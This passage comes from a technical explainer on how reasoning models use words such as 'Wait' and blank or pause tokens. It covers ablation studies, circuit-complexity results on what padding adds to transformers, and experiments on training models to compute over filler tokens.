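| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus, 2025 | 59.3 | 62.7 | 16,257 | 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B, 2024 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 12,720 | 10,732 |
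| Qwen3-32B, 2025 | 66.7 | 64.4 | 14,987 | 12,930 |

Each exam has 30 questions and each model took it five times, so even the largest change in accuracy is about five answers out of 150. The reduction in tokens is much clearer.

The models still checked their work, though. On one problem, Qwen3-32B normally went through essentially the same algebra five times. With the words blocked, it still rejected a false solution and checked the remaining one in both of the original equations. So the blocked words aren't necessary for reflection, and a model that can't write "Wait" may introduce the same thought in another way. Qian and colleagues also found that when they blocked "Wait", the model sometimes wrote "But wait", and its accuracy recovered slightly.

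### Why the tests disagree

The findings differ partly because researchers remove different words. The peak words of Qian and colleagues include "So", "The" and "Let", which a model needs for ordinary mathematical prose, so removing them could hurt accuracy even if removing "Wait" had no effect. The choice of words also matters in the experiments on QwQ-32B. Wang and colleagues found little change in its accuracy, whereas Hwang and colleagues saw its average over three benchmarks fall from 74.7% to 70.1% when they blocked the words most associated with wrong answers. For this model, those words were "This", "If", "In", "The" and "Alternatively", and did not include "Wait".

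How a model was trained may also matter. Wang and colleagues repeated their test on smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating larger ones rather than through extensive reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 points on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained by imitation depend on the wording of the examples they learned from. But these models had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, while the one trained with reinforcement learning had 32 billion, so size could also explain the difference.

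*Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same blocking method to two other models trained by imitation, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Across four benchmarks, average accuracy stayed the same in the smaller model and rose by 1.4 points in the larger. The questions were mostly easier than AIME problems, and the researchers limited each response to 4,096 tokens, whereas Wang and colleagues allowed 32,768. A tight limit favours blocking, because a shorter response is more likely to reach an answer before the limit.

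Blocking these words can also lower accuracy. In Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model that reasons about images, it shortened responses on one difficult benchmark by 60%, and accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%.

None of these tests can show whether a model computes anything at "Wait" itself, because each one removes the text after the word as well. If blocking "Wait" also stops the model from writing "76 is osmium", losing that sentence could cause a wrong final answer. If the model writes "Actually, 76 is osmium" instead, a correct answer doesn't show that "Wait" was useless, since "Actually" may have the same effect. An experimenter could separate the effect of "Wait" from that of the sentence after it by deleting only "Wait" and keeping "76 is osmium".

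### Before and after the answer becomes clear

"Wait" may have different effects depending on how far the model has got in its reasoning. Hwang and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning at successive points, asked for an answer each time and recorded the probability of the correct answer. For the answer 80, this would be the probability of "8" multiplied by the probability of "0" after "8". When the model eventually answered correctly, the probability usually rose suddenly. They located this rise at the point where the average of the next four measurements most exceeded the average of the previous four.

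They call a "wait" before the jump a *rethink* and one after it a *recall*. In the tungsten example, "Wait, 76 is osmium" is probably a rethink, because 80 is unlikely to be the model's top answer while it is still using 76 as tungsten's atomic number. If the model reached 80 and then wrote "Wait, let me double-check", that "wait" would be a recall.

This distinction suggests why blocking the words often saves tokens with little loss of accuracy. After the jump, the model already favours the right answer, so it can often skip another check. Removing a rethink is riskier because the model may still be heading for a wrong answer. Hard problems should involve more rethinks, which fits the larger losses that Wang and colleagues found on AIME 2025.

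Hwang and colleagues also compared two models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base: R1-32B, trained on about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B, trained on about 1,000. s1.1-32B wrote about one and a half times as many rethinks, but a rethink in R1-32B was about four times as likely to come before a steep rise in the probability of the right answer, defined as a rise of more than 80% within 384 tokens. Writing "Wait" is therefore not enough to produce such a rise. s1.1-32B seems to have learned to write the word often without learning as well as R1-32B when to use it or what to do next.

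The labels can't show that rethinks cause jumps, because a rethink is defined as a "wait" that comes before a jump. A 384-token window can also hold several paragraphs of ordinary reasoning. Hwang and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and say that testing the role of "wait" would require intervening on individual occurrences.

### What the word passes on

An experiment by Ling and colleagues nearly separates the word from the activations that led to it. A 32-billion-parameter model chose the first token of each paragraph, and a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the rest. The larger model mostly supplied words such as "So", "Wait", "Let" and "But", which made up only 2.9% of the output. Average accuracy was still 6.2% higher than when the smaller model worked alone.

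The smaller model received only the word the larger model chose, such as "Wait" instead of "So", and not the activations that led to the choice. A well-placed "Wait" can indicate roughly that the last step should be checked, but it can't supply details such as tungsten's atomic number, which the smaller model had to find itself.

Where the word appears also matters. When Ling and colleagues opened each paragraph with a word chosen at random from eight, including "Wait", "So" and "Therefore", the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 4.3 points on average. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, it fell from 45.0% to 37.3%. The opening word a model usually chooses must therefore reflect something useful about the state of its reasoning before it writes that word.

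Adding these words makes their effect on later text easy to see. Ding and colleagues inserted a single "wait" into 100 responses that originally had none, and the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. Qian and colleagues appended words such as "So" and "Hmm" when a model had finished with tokens to spare, so that it would keep reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy continued to improve beyond 1,024 tokens, where it had previously levelled off. On AIME 2024, the method sometimes did worse at first and pulled ahead only beyond 6,144 tokens. Ling and colleagues also had another model classify the paragraphs in a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning, and those that opened with "Wait" were consistently reflections on earlier work. (If the classifier could see the opening word, it may have relied on it.)

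The cue claim therefore has good support, but there is less evidence about storage. Ling and colleagues trained a linear readout to estimate from an activation how much of its reasoning the model had completed. The estimates tracked the true figure well after smoothing, and they tended to drop at words such as "Wait". This suggests that the activations contain a rough estimate of the remaining work, similar to the length estimate at the opening think tag. But the same drop would appear if the readout had only learned that more text usually follows "Wait".

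Steering the activations just before "Wait" could show whether the model has already detected a problem. Hwang and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues that links the word to activation patterns and uses those patterns to control reasoning. If such steering worked, it would locate the decision to recheck, but it wouldn't show that the model had already found the right answer.

Whenever a model generated a word such as "Wait" or "Hmm", Qian and colleagues ran the word's activation through one of the middle or upper layers a second time. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 20% in relative terms, which could mean going from ten correct answers to twelve on the 30-question exam. Extra processing at those points can therefore change the outcome, but without the same treatment at ordinary words, there is no reason to think that "Wait" is special.

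These experiments don't test the dependence claim. Testing it would require patching the activations at "Wait" while keeping the word and the text after it the same, so that the model can't write out the missing value again.

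## What can blank tokens add to a transformer in principle?

When a model writes a word such as "Wait", the new text that follows may account for any benefit. A row of dots introduces no such text, so any calculation has to take place in the activations at the dots' positions. Theorists can therefore prove limits on what blank tokens could add, whatever a particular model has learned.

### Width and depth

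Extra positions increase a computation's width, the number of steps that can run in parallel. They hardly increase its depth, the length of the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measured the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models. They broke every operation into steps that combine at most two numbers, then bounded the longest path from the input tokens to the next output token. For the 27-billion-parameter model and a context of $T$ tokens, they found that it has at most

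$$11{,}322 + 20\,\log_2 T$$

steps. The length of the context matters only because attention adds up contributions from $T$ positions. Adding them in pairs, then adding the pair sums in pairs, and so on, takes $\log_2 T$ rounds. Doubling the length of a prompt with dots therefore adds 20 steps to a path of more than 11,000.

Written reasoning avoids this limit because each token the model writes becomes input to the bottom layer. A hundred written tokens allow a path roughly a hundred times as long. With dots, the experimenter has fixed the next token in advance, so whatever the top layer computes at a dot is discarded. The same is true when a model writes its own filler, as long as it writes the same filler for every question.

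The limit still applies to recent models. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar measure closely follows the number of layers in most open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who said the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

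A transformer can carry out any step-by-step procedure if it can write enough tokens. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that $t(n)$ reasoning tokens are enough for any problem that takes $t(n)$ steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Such proofs typically use the tokens to record the machine's state and memory as it runs, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). But if the number of reasoning tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer stays within the limits that apply without reasoning tokens.

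### AC0 and TC0

Theorists describe those limits by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes one bit from its input bits. Solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length $n$, and the comparison depends on how their size and depth grow with $n$.

**AC0** contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. A gate may have any number of inputs, but the number of gates must grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length $n$, such as $n^3$. One such problem is checking whether a list of digits contains two that sum to 10. A small group of gates checks each pair, and one OR gate combines the results.

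**TC0** adds threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. The standard example is parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) explains that no AC0 circuit family can solve parity, but two layers of threshold gates can. In the first layer, gate $k$ outputs 1 if at least $k$ of the bits are 1. For the string 1011, gates 1, 2 and 3 output 1 and gate 4 outputs 0. The second layer adds these outputs with alternating signs, $1 - 1 + 1 - 0 = 1$, which gives 1 for odd counts and 0 for even ones.

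Nearly all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that some ordinary problems are outside TC0, such as working out the final order of five cups after a long series of swaps, or deciding whether any route connects two points in a network.

A problem's class depends on the best available method for solving it, not the one people usually use. For example, fixed-depth threshold circuits can multiply two numbers of any length, even though the carries in long multiplication make it look serial.

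### Sixteen blank tokens and four numbers

Suppose a model has to decide whether any two numbers in the list 3, 8, 5, 7 sum to 10. Put 16 blank tokens after the list, one for each ordered pair of positions in it, and number them from 0 to 15. Blank $v$ gets the positions

$$i = \lfloor v/4 \rfloor + 1, \qquad j = (v \bmod 4) + 1$$

so blank 3 gets positions 1 and 4, which hold the numbers 3 and 7. The calculation then has four stages:

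1. At each blank, the network works out $i$ and $j$ from the blank's place in the row.
2. One attention head fetches the $i$-th number and another fetches the $j$-th.
3. The feedforward network adds the two numbers and records a 1 if the sum is 10 and $i \neq j$. Otherwise it records a 0.
4. In a later layer, the final position attends equally to all 16 blanks and receives the average of their results. Any average above zero means that at least one pair matched.

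These are the sums at the 16 blanks, with the first number of each pair on the left and the second along the top:

| | 3 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 6 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| **8** | 11 | 16 | 13 | 15 |
| **5** | 8 | 13 | 10 | 12 |
| **7** | 10 | 15 | 12 | 14 |

The tens in the corners are valid matches, 3 + 7 and 7 + 3. The ten in the middle uses the 5 twice, so stage 3 requires $i \neq j$ to exclude it. The final average is 2/16, so the model answers "yes".

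The network does all 16 checks at the same time. A list of 100 numbers would need 10,000 blanks but no extra layers. Its blanks also meet the strictest standard for carrying computation. If an experimenter replaced the blanks' activations with those from a run on 3, 8, 5, 6, where no pair sums to 10, the answer would change to "no" even though the list in the prompt still contained the 7.

However, a transformer doesn't need blanks for this problem. Pfau and colleagues point out that it can match pairs in a single ordinary forward pass. Attention already compares every position with every earlier one, so at the position of the 7 the model can search for a 3.

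Matching triples is harder because the number of triples in a list grows with $n^3$, while a layer of attention makes only about $n^2$ comparisons. With $n^2$ blanks, each blank can hold the sum of one pair, and the next attention layer can search for a third number that completes the triple. Pfau and colleagues think a transformer probably can't match triples in long lists without blanks, though this is unproven, and they chose this problem for their training experiments. They cite a rough estimate that a transformer with only 10 million parameters could handle lists of up to 10,000 numbers without blanks, but they consider it unrealistic.

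### From pairs to everything in TC0

The pair question has a short form in logic:

$$\exists i\, \exists j\; (i \neq j \,\wedge\, x_i + x_j = 10)$$

For a formula with two variables, $n^2$ blanks are enough to give every combination of values its own position. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) extend this to formulas with $k$ variables and $n^k$ blanks. At each blank, the network stores whether each part of the formula is true for that blank's combination of values.

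The layers evaluate the formula from the inside out, starting with comparisons such as $i \neq j$. The feedforward network then handles "and", "or" and "not", because each needs only values already stored at the same blank. To evaluate "there is a $j$", each blank attends to the $n$ blanks that have the same values for every variable except possibly $j$. This gives the fraction $c/n$, where $c$ is the number of those blanks at which the inner formula is true. The formula is true for at least one $j$ if the fraction exceeds $1/(2n)$, and for every $j$ if it exceeds $(2n-1)/(2n)$.

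The causal mask prevents a blank from attending to blanks later in the row. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this problem by adding a new copy of the row for each layer, so that every copy can attend to all of the previous one.

They also allow formulas of the form "for most pairs of positions, ...". Logicians had already shown that first-order formulas with this addition describe TC0 exactly, so transformers with enough blanks can solve every problem in the class. They can't go further either, as Pfau and colleagues had argued. A circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can simulate a transformer on $n$ tokens, and adding polynomially many blanks leaves the circuit's size polynomial and its depth fixed. Fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many blank tokens therefore recognise exactly TC0. (The precise statement concerns *uniform* TC0, in which a simple procedure must generate the circuits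 for all input lengths.)

Going beyond TC0 takes more depth, which a model can gain by running the same block of layers several times. For example, a model can use repeated passes to check whether a route connects two points in a network. The first pass can find all routes of two steps, the next can join these into routes of four, and the next into routes of eight, so about ten passes are enough for a network of a thousand points.

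Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a padded transformer that repeats its layers about $\log^d n$ times can solve exactly the problems in TC$^d$, the class solvable by threshold circuits whose depth grows at that rate. Together, the classes for all values of $d$ make up NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. Written reasoning is still more powerful, assuming that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions have no fast parallel ones. A standard transformer runs each layer only once per token, so dots in a prompt can't provide the extra depth that comes from repeating layers.

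### Are the blanks ever necessary?

The equivalence with TC0 doesn't settle whether a transformer could solve the same problems without blanks. London and Kanade give the first formal proof that, in one setting, removing the blanks reduces the set of problems a transformer can solve.

In that setting the transformer has constant precision, meaning it stores each number in a fixed number of bits regardless of input length. It therefore can't count accurately over long inputs, so it can't compute threshold gates. London and Kanade prove that such transformers can solve every problem in AC0 with polynomially many pause tokens, but only some of those problems without any.

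The first half of the proof turns a circuit into a transformer. Each gate and each wire gets its own pause token. The positional encodings mark each token's position and also describe how the gates connect. Two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. The first layer copies earlier results to the wires, and the second combines them at the gates.

The second half is a counting argument. A circuit whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$ can simulate any given transformer that has no pause tokens. But for any such power, AC0 contains problems that need larger circuits, so there are always some AC0 problems that the transformer cannot solve.

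This argument applies to non-uniform transformers, which may have unrelated weights for different input lengths. If one simple procedure has to generate all the weights, London and Kanade can prove a gap only at fixed depth and with far more pause tokens. The number could be $2^{(\log_2 n)^2}$, for example, which is $2^{100}$ for an input of 1,024 tokens.

In the other setting they study, the number of bits of precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. Transformers with pause tokens can then compute exactly the functions in TC0, but nobody has proved that transformers without them can compute less, because too little is known about what threshold circuits can't do. This setting is probably closer to ordinary use than the constant-precision one, where the strict proof applies. Sixteen bits are enough to number 65,536 positions, and London and Kanade judged that testing the constant-precision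 case would take either unrealistically long inputs or heavily compressed models.

London and Kanade also prove that pause tokens can't generally replace layers. For any number of layers, a transformer with some larger number of layers can solve problems that the shallower one can't solve even with polynomially many pause tokens. Where extra width can make up for less depth, the width needed can still be very large. To compute the parity of $n$ bits with AND, OR and NOT gates, a circuit of depth $l$ needs about $2^{n^{1/(l-1)}}$ gates. For 100 bits, ignoring constant factors in the exponent, it needs about a thousand gates at depth 3 but $2^{100}$ at depth 2.

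### Learning parity with pause tokens

London and Kanade then tried to train small transformers to compute parity. Each had two layers, four attention heads and vectors of 32 numbers, and the inputs ranged from 20 to 300 bits. They compared an ordinary causal transformer that answered at once, a transformer without the causal mask, and a causal transformer with one pause token for every input bit.

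When they trained models on the final answer alone, none did better than chance at any length. So they added hints, which were target values for the intermediate positions. At pause token $k$, the model had to predict whether the input contained at least $k$ ones, which is what gate $k$ computes in the two-layer circuit for parity.

With hints, the accuracy of the causal transformer without pause tokens had fallen to chance by the time inputs reached 100 bits. The one without a causal mask stayed close to perfect until about 200 bits, and the one with pause tokens did better still. London and Kanade attribute much of the difference to the causal mask. Every first-layer gate in the parity circuit needs the whole input, but in a causal transformer only the last position can attend to all of it. Pause tokens placed after the input add more positions that can attend to the whole input.

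However, the three arrangements received different hints. Without pause tokens, the causal transformer can count all the ones only at the last position, so its hints were the parities of the bits up to each position. Computing each of those is itself a parity problem, and these harder targets may explain some of the gap. The hints at the pause tokens also specified what to compute there, so the experiment shows that a model can be trained to do a useful calculation at blank positions, but not that it can find one on its own.

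### How much the idealisations matter

Real transformers differ from the ones in these proofs. Merrill and Sabharwal, for instance, use averaging hard attention, in which a position attends only to the best-matching keys and weights them equally. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every key some weight.

Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, checked which of these choices affect the results. With polynomially many blanks, the type of attention doesn't matter, and neither does the length of the vectors, as long as each position has at least about $\log_2 n$ bits of storage in total. Depth and numerical precision do matter. Constant precision leads to AC0 and growing precision leads to TC0, but precision beyond the logarithm of the input length adds nothing.

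Real models meet the storage condition easily. At 16 bits per number, each of DeepSeek V3's vectors holds about 115,000 bits, and 17 bits are enough to give each of 131,072 positions its own number.

The constructions still differ from real models in some ways. The proofs allow softmax attention to become sharper as inputs get longer, which may be necessary for it to imitate hard attention. The constructions also rely on rounding in fixed-point arithmetic to turn small differences into exact decisions. Svete and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to floating-point numbers, which language models normally use.

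The number of blanks is a bigger obstacle. A 20-token question would need 400 blanks for two variables and 8,000 for three, whereas experimenters often add ten or fifty. Some problems surely need fewer, since only the four numbers matter in the pair example, not the rest of the prompt, but existing proofs don't establish the minimum. The theorems also describe how requirements grow with the length of the input. A fixed row of ten dots doesn't grow with the input, so it adds nothing in the theorems' terms, even if it helps a particular model on a particular question.

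The proofs also show only that suitable weights exist. In the pair example, each blank must get a different pair, although the blanks differ only in position. Nothing obvious would lead a model that has never trained on such a task to divide the work this way. Svete and colleagues make no claims about whether training would find such weights, and London and Kanade list the question as open.

### Which tasks should gain

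If a model uses blank tokens for computation, they should help most when a question splits into many separate checks whose results the model can combine at the end, and should help little when each step depends on the previous one.

| Task | What limits the model without written reasoning | Gain to expect from blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Does any pair in a short list sum to 10? | Nothing, in principle | Little or none |
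| Does any triple in a long list sum to 10? | Too many combinations for the available positions | Possibly large |
| Is the number of 1s in a long string odd? | Too few positions that can attend to the whole string | Possibly large in shallow models |
| In what order are five cups after 1,000 swaps? | Too few layers for the chain of steps | Little |

Written reasoning, by contrast, should help most on long chains of dependent steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports this pattern, with benefits only on benchmarks built from P-complete problems, which theorists believe have no fast parallel solution, and none on tasks in TC0. It also cites older results for Codex, an OpenAI programming model, whose success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each operation added to a chain. A limit on depth could explain that drop, but so could a model simply getting each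 operation wrong more than half the time.

The order of words in a question may also matter. Pfau and colleagues note that a model can't start work on its input if the prompt gives the task only at the end, as when a question follows a long document. The original question about tungsten and carbon names the property before each element, so the model can recall each atomic number at the element's name and doesn't strictly need dots. If the prompt instead begins "Take tungsten and carbon" and only then asks for the sum of their atomic numbers, the model has no information at either name about which property to recall. Dots at the end would add positions after both the elements and the question, so filler should help more with this version.

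However, adding dots doesn't give a model more layers, so it can't help when a question needs more sequential steps than the layers can perform. Answering "Which element's atomic number is tungsten's minus carbon's?" requires recalling two atomic numbers, subtracting them to get 68, and recalling that element 68 is erbium. The model can do the first two recalls in parallel, but the subtraction needs both results, and the last recall needs the result of the subtraction.

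## Can a model be trained to compute over blank tokens?

Even when suitable weights have been proven to exist, training may not find them. Training changes a model's weights in small steps meant to reduce its error, and it can stall long before reaching a solution that works. Researchers have tried to teach models to use blank tokens since at least 2023, and have had the most success with small networks given detailed guidance.

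### Thinking tokens in a recurrent network

In *Thinking Tokens for Language Modeling*, an early trial, Herel and Mikolov (2024) put a thinking token after every word in the text for a recurrent network with one hidden layer. The network updates a running state once per token, so an extra token gives it another sequential step, which a blank token doesn't give a transformer. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

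Perplexity fell on some sentences that involve numbers. For "What is the remainder when 8922293 is divided by 263? 18", it fell from 16.8 to 13.1. But Herel and Mikolov had searched for the sentences with the largest differences, and their word-by-word figures show that the network hadn't improved at division. The probability of the word "remainder" rose from 5.9% to 39.1%, while the probability of the answer, 18, fell from 2.02% to 1.92%.

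On whole datasets, the tokens either left perplexity unchanged, as on mathematics questions (19.8), or made it worse, as on Wikipedia text, where it rose from 76.8 to 82.4. Adding two or three tokens after each word made perplexity worse on all four datasets, perhaps because the network was more likely to lose information from before the tokens. Transformers are less prone to this problem because they can attend directly to earlier words.

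### Pause tokens from pretraining onwards

Goyal and colleagues had more success with transformers. For pretraining, they inserted about 205 pause tokens at random places in each sequence of 2,048 tokens, then trimmed the sequence back to its original length. Models with and without pauses each processed 200 billion tokens, so the pause models were trained on about 10% less real text.

They didn't want the model to spend effort on predicting pauses, so they skipped every loss term whose target was a pause. If $\tilde p$ is the text with pauses inserted and $f$ is the model, the loss is

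$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k\,:\,\tilde p_{k+1} \neq \text{pause}} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(\tilde p_{k+1},\, f(\tilde p_{1:k})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. Suppose the text is "Tungsten is a dense metal" with two pauses after "a". The loss ignores the model's predictions at "a" and at the first pause, because a pause comes next in both cases. At the second pause, the model has to predict "dense", and it can use the activations at both pauses to do so.

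In fine-tuning, the pauses came after the question, and only the answer counted towards the loss. Goyal and colleagues compared all four combinations of pretraining and fine-tuning with and without pauses. These are the scores for the 1-billion-parameter model, using whichever of ten or fifty pauses in fine-tuning worked better:

| Task | No pauses | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
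| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonSenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| Web Questions (facts) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
| CoQA (questions about a text) | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
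| PhysicalIQA | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

Pauses in both stages helped on eight of the nine tasks, but most of the gains were small. The one-point gain on GSM8K is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The SQuAD gain is much too large to be explained by that variation, though it disappeared in the 130-million-parameter model. The repeated runs varied only the fine-tuning, so they don't measure how much two pretraining runs would differ by chance.

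Adding pauses only in fine-tuning gave mixed results. Goyal and colleagues conjecture that ordinary pretraining strongly biases a model towards answering quickly. The model has already learned from 200 billion tokens to predict the next word without extra positions, and a few thousand steps of fine-tuning may not be enough to undo this.

The pauses mattered when the models answered as well as during training. Pretraining with pauses and then dropping them gave clear gains on only two tasks, CoQA and PhysicalIQA. A model trained with pauses in both stages did drastically worse when it had to answer without any, although with half the usual number it still beat the standard model. These tests suggest the model had learned to use the pauses, but they varied only the number of tokens. A model trained with ten pauses might do badly without them because the prompt looks unfamiliar. Goyal and colleagues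 didn't examine or replace the activations at the pauses, so they couldn't tell whether the model did worse for this reason or because it had lost results stored there.

### Three numbers that sum to zero

Pfau and colleagues used the triple-matching problem, called 3SUM, for which they knew what the blanks should compute. In their version, the input is a list of short strings of digits, and the model has to say whether the list contains three strings whose digits add up to a number ending in 0 at every position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three strings meet this condition, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits.

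They trained a four-layer, 34-million-parameter transformer from scratch on 10 million examples. In one format, the model wrote out the sum of each pair before answering. For the list above, it would write 70 for the first two strings, 27 for the first and third, and so on. At the last pair, it would name the string that completes the triple. In another format, dots replaced all of these steps. A separate model had to answer immediately.

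Pfau and colleagues also tested an easier task. The model counted pairs that sum to zero, but the digits were written in one of ten codes, and the prompt showed which code only at the end of the list.

| Task | Written steps (%) | Filler (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM, 12 strings of three digits | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Coded pairs | 95.1 | 93.6 | 78.7 |

The model without filler scored 66% on 3SUM, close to what guessing would achieve, even though it trained for five times as many passes through the data. It could solve lists of six strings, so it had learned something about the task but couldn't extend it to longer lists. The second result is harder to interpret because the filler repeated the coded numbers with dots between them. Those repeats carry information about the problem and let the model process each number again after it has received the code.

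Success on 3SUM depended on the training data. The model that scored 100% was trained on equal parts filler sequences and sequences with the pair sums written out. Training on filler sequences alone left accuracy at about 71% on lists of 14 strings in all three runs, no better than with no filler.

The kind of written steps used in training also mattered. Pfau and colleagues tried chains more like human working, which looked for triples whose first digits summed to zero and checked the other digits only for those. In eight of nine runs, models trained on a mixture of these chains and filler failed to use the dots. This is probably because a step in these chains may depend on an earlier written result, which a row of dots doesn't supply. A pair sum, by contrast, depends only on the input, so the layers that learn to compute it when the model writes it out can also compute it at a dot.

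### Taking away some of the dots

To find out what happens at the dots, Pfau and colleagues took a model trained on lists of 14 strings and 184 dots, and retrained only its final attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. Fourteen strings form 91 pairs, so an efficient method would need about half of the 184 dots.

The retrained layer might have been computing the answer itself, so the researchers ran the same test on lists that a model could solve without filler. On those lists, the layer reached 100% accuracy with just 2% of the dots. It relied on many dots only when the problem was too hard to solve without them.

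This is good evidence for the storage claim, since the frozen layers left something useful at the dots and the answer became less accurate without it. The evidence for dependence is less direct, because the retrained layer isn't the one the model originally answered with. The test also doesn't show which sum is stored at which dot, which would take a readout such as the logit lens.

It did help explain the one exception among the nine runs with the more human-like chains. That model scored above 95% on lists of ten strings, but it was still 93.0% accurate with only a tenth of its dots, so it probably solved the problem with little help from them.

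### Why a solution can exist and still be hard to learn

Training needs partial progress to raise the model's score. If a half-right method scores no better than guessing, training has no signal to move the model toward the right one.

The standard example is a version of parity in which only some of the bits count. Each of $n$ bits is $+1$ or $-1$, and the answer is the product of the bits in a secret set $S$ of $k$ positions:

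$$y = \prod_{j \in S} b_j$$

There are about 145 million ways to choose a secret set of 16 positions from 30 bits. A model that has found 15 of the 16 still does no better than chance. The missing bit is $+1$ half the time and $-1$ half the time, so the product of the other 15 bits matches the correct answer on exactly half of all inputs. The gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error, is therefore almost useless until the model has the whole set.

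*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof of this difficulty. A model trained only on final answers can't do meaningfully better than chance if the number of examples and training steps grows only polynomially in $n$ and the gradients contain a small error. A transformer of modest size can represent the solution, so the obstacle is the lack of intermediate targets.

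They then show how training on written steps can produce a model that needs only blanks. The secret bits form a tree. The model multiplies the 16 bits in pairs to get 8 products, multiplies those to get 4, then 2, and then the answer. Training begins with all the intermediate products visible. In the next stage, zeros replace the 8 lowest products, so the model has to compute them in its activations. Zeros then replace the next 4 and finally the last 2. Each of the model's four layers learns one level of the tree.

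The error jumped at each change of stage and then quickly fell back to near zero. By the end, the model received only the input and a row of zeros, and it got every validation example right. Its attention at each blank had settled on the two values that had to be multiplied there.

But Huang and colleagues gave this model a lot of help. They fixed in advance which layer worked at which positions, restricted attention to match the tree, and supplied a function that multiplies two bits. Training only had to find the right pairs of positions. London and Kanade's pause-token transformers learned parity only when the training specified what to compute at each pause, and the pair sums gave similar guidance for 3SUM. In each case, the researchers already knew a parallel method and designed the training around it.

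Developers rarely have such a method for ordinary questions, but they do have plenty of written reasoning. Deng and colleagues devised a way to train on it by removing a few steps at a time. Baherwani and colleagues report that this brought a model to over 50% on GSM8K with no visible reasoning. However, the original version shortens the text as it removes steps, so no blank tokens remain, and the model has to do the computation at the positions of the question and the answer.

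### Does one shared embedding get in the way?

Vennam, Valente and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, suspected a more specific problem. Every copy of a thinking token has the same embedding $e$, so the gradient for that embedding is a sum over all the copies:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}$$

where $x_j$ is the input vector at the $j$-th copy. If the loss would fall by moving $e$ one way at one copy and the opposite way at another, the two terms cancel. In written reasoning, different steps mostly use different tokens, so their gradients interfere less.

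Their thinking tokens did perform poorly. When they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, it scored 6.3% with no intermediate tokens, 4.5% with thinking tokens and 18.7% with written steps. They also trained a small model on multiplication. On two-digit problems, thinking tokens raised its accuracy from 0% to 7.3%, compared with about 92% for written steps. The embedding shared by the thinking tokens barely changed during training and received little cumulative gradient. When they used two thinking tokens with separate embeddings, both embeddings clearly changed.

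These measurements don't show that the embedding caused the poor results. Vennam and colleagues report no accuracy scores for the version with two embeddings, so there is no evidence that clearer gradients improved the answers. A small cumulative gradient could also mean that the model wasn't using the tokens, in which case changing their embedding would hardly affect the loss.

The embedding may not need to change much, since a blank token gets all its information about the question through attention. The 3SUM model reached 100% accuracy with identical dots, and the pause tokens that helped on SQuAD also shared one embedding. So a single embedding doesn't generally prevent a model from learning to use blank tokens, although it could slow learning. The lack of useful intermediate targets explains more of the evidence, including the failure on 3SUM when the model trained only on filler.

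### Choosing where the pauses go

More recent work places pauses throughout a text instead of in a block before the answer. *Pause-Tuning for Long-Context Comprehension* (2025), which builds on the pause tokens of Goyal and colleagues, puts one after each paragraph of a long document. This is meant to spread the model's attention more evenly. A method called DIT inserts pauses before words to which the model gives a low probability. DIT needs two passes through the training text, whereas the adaptive-pause method in *Catch Your Breath* (2025) needs only one but uses more pauses.

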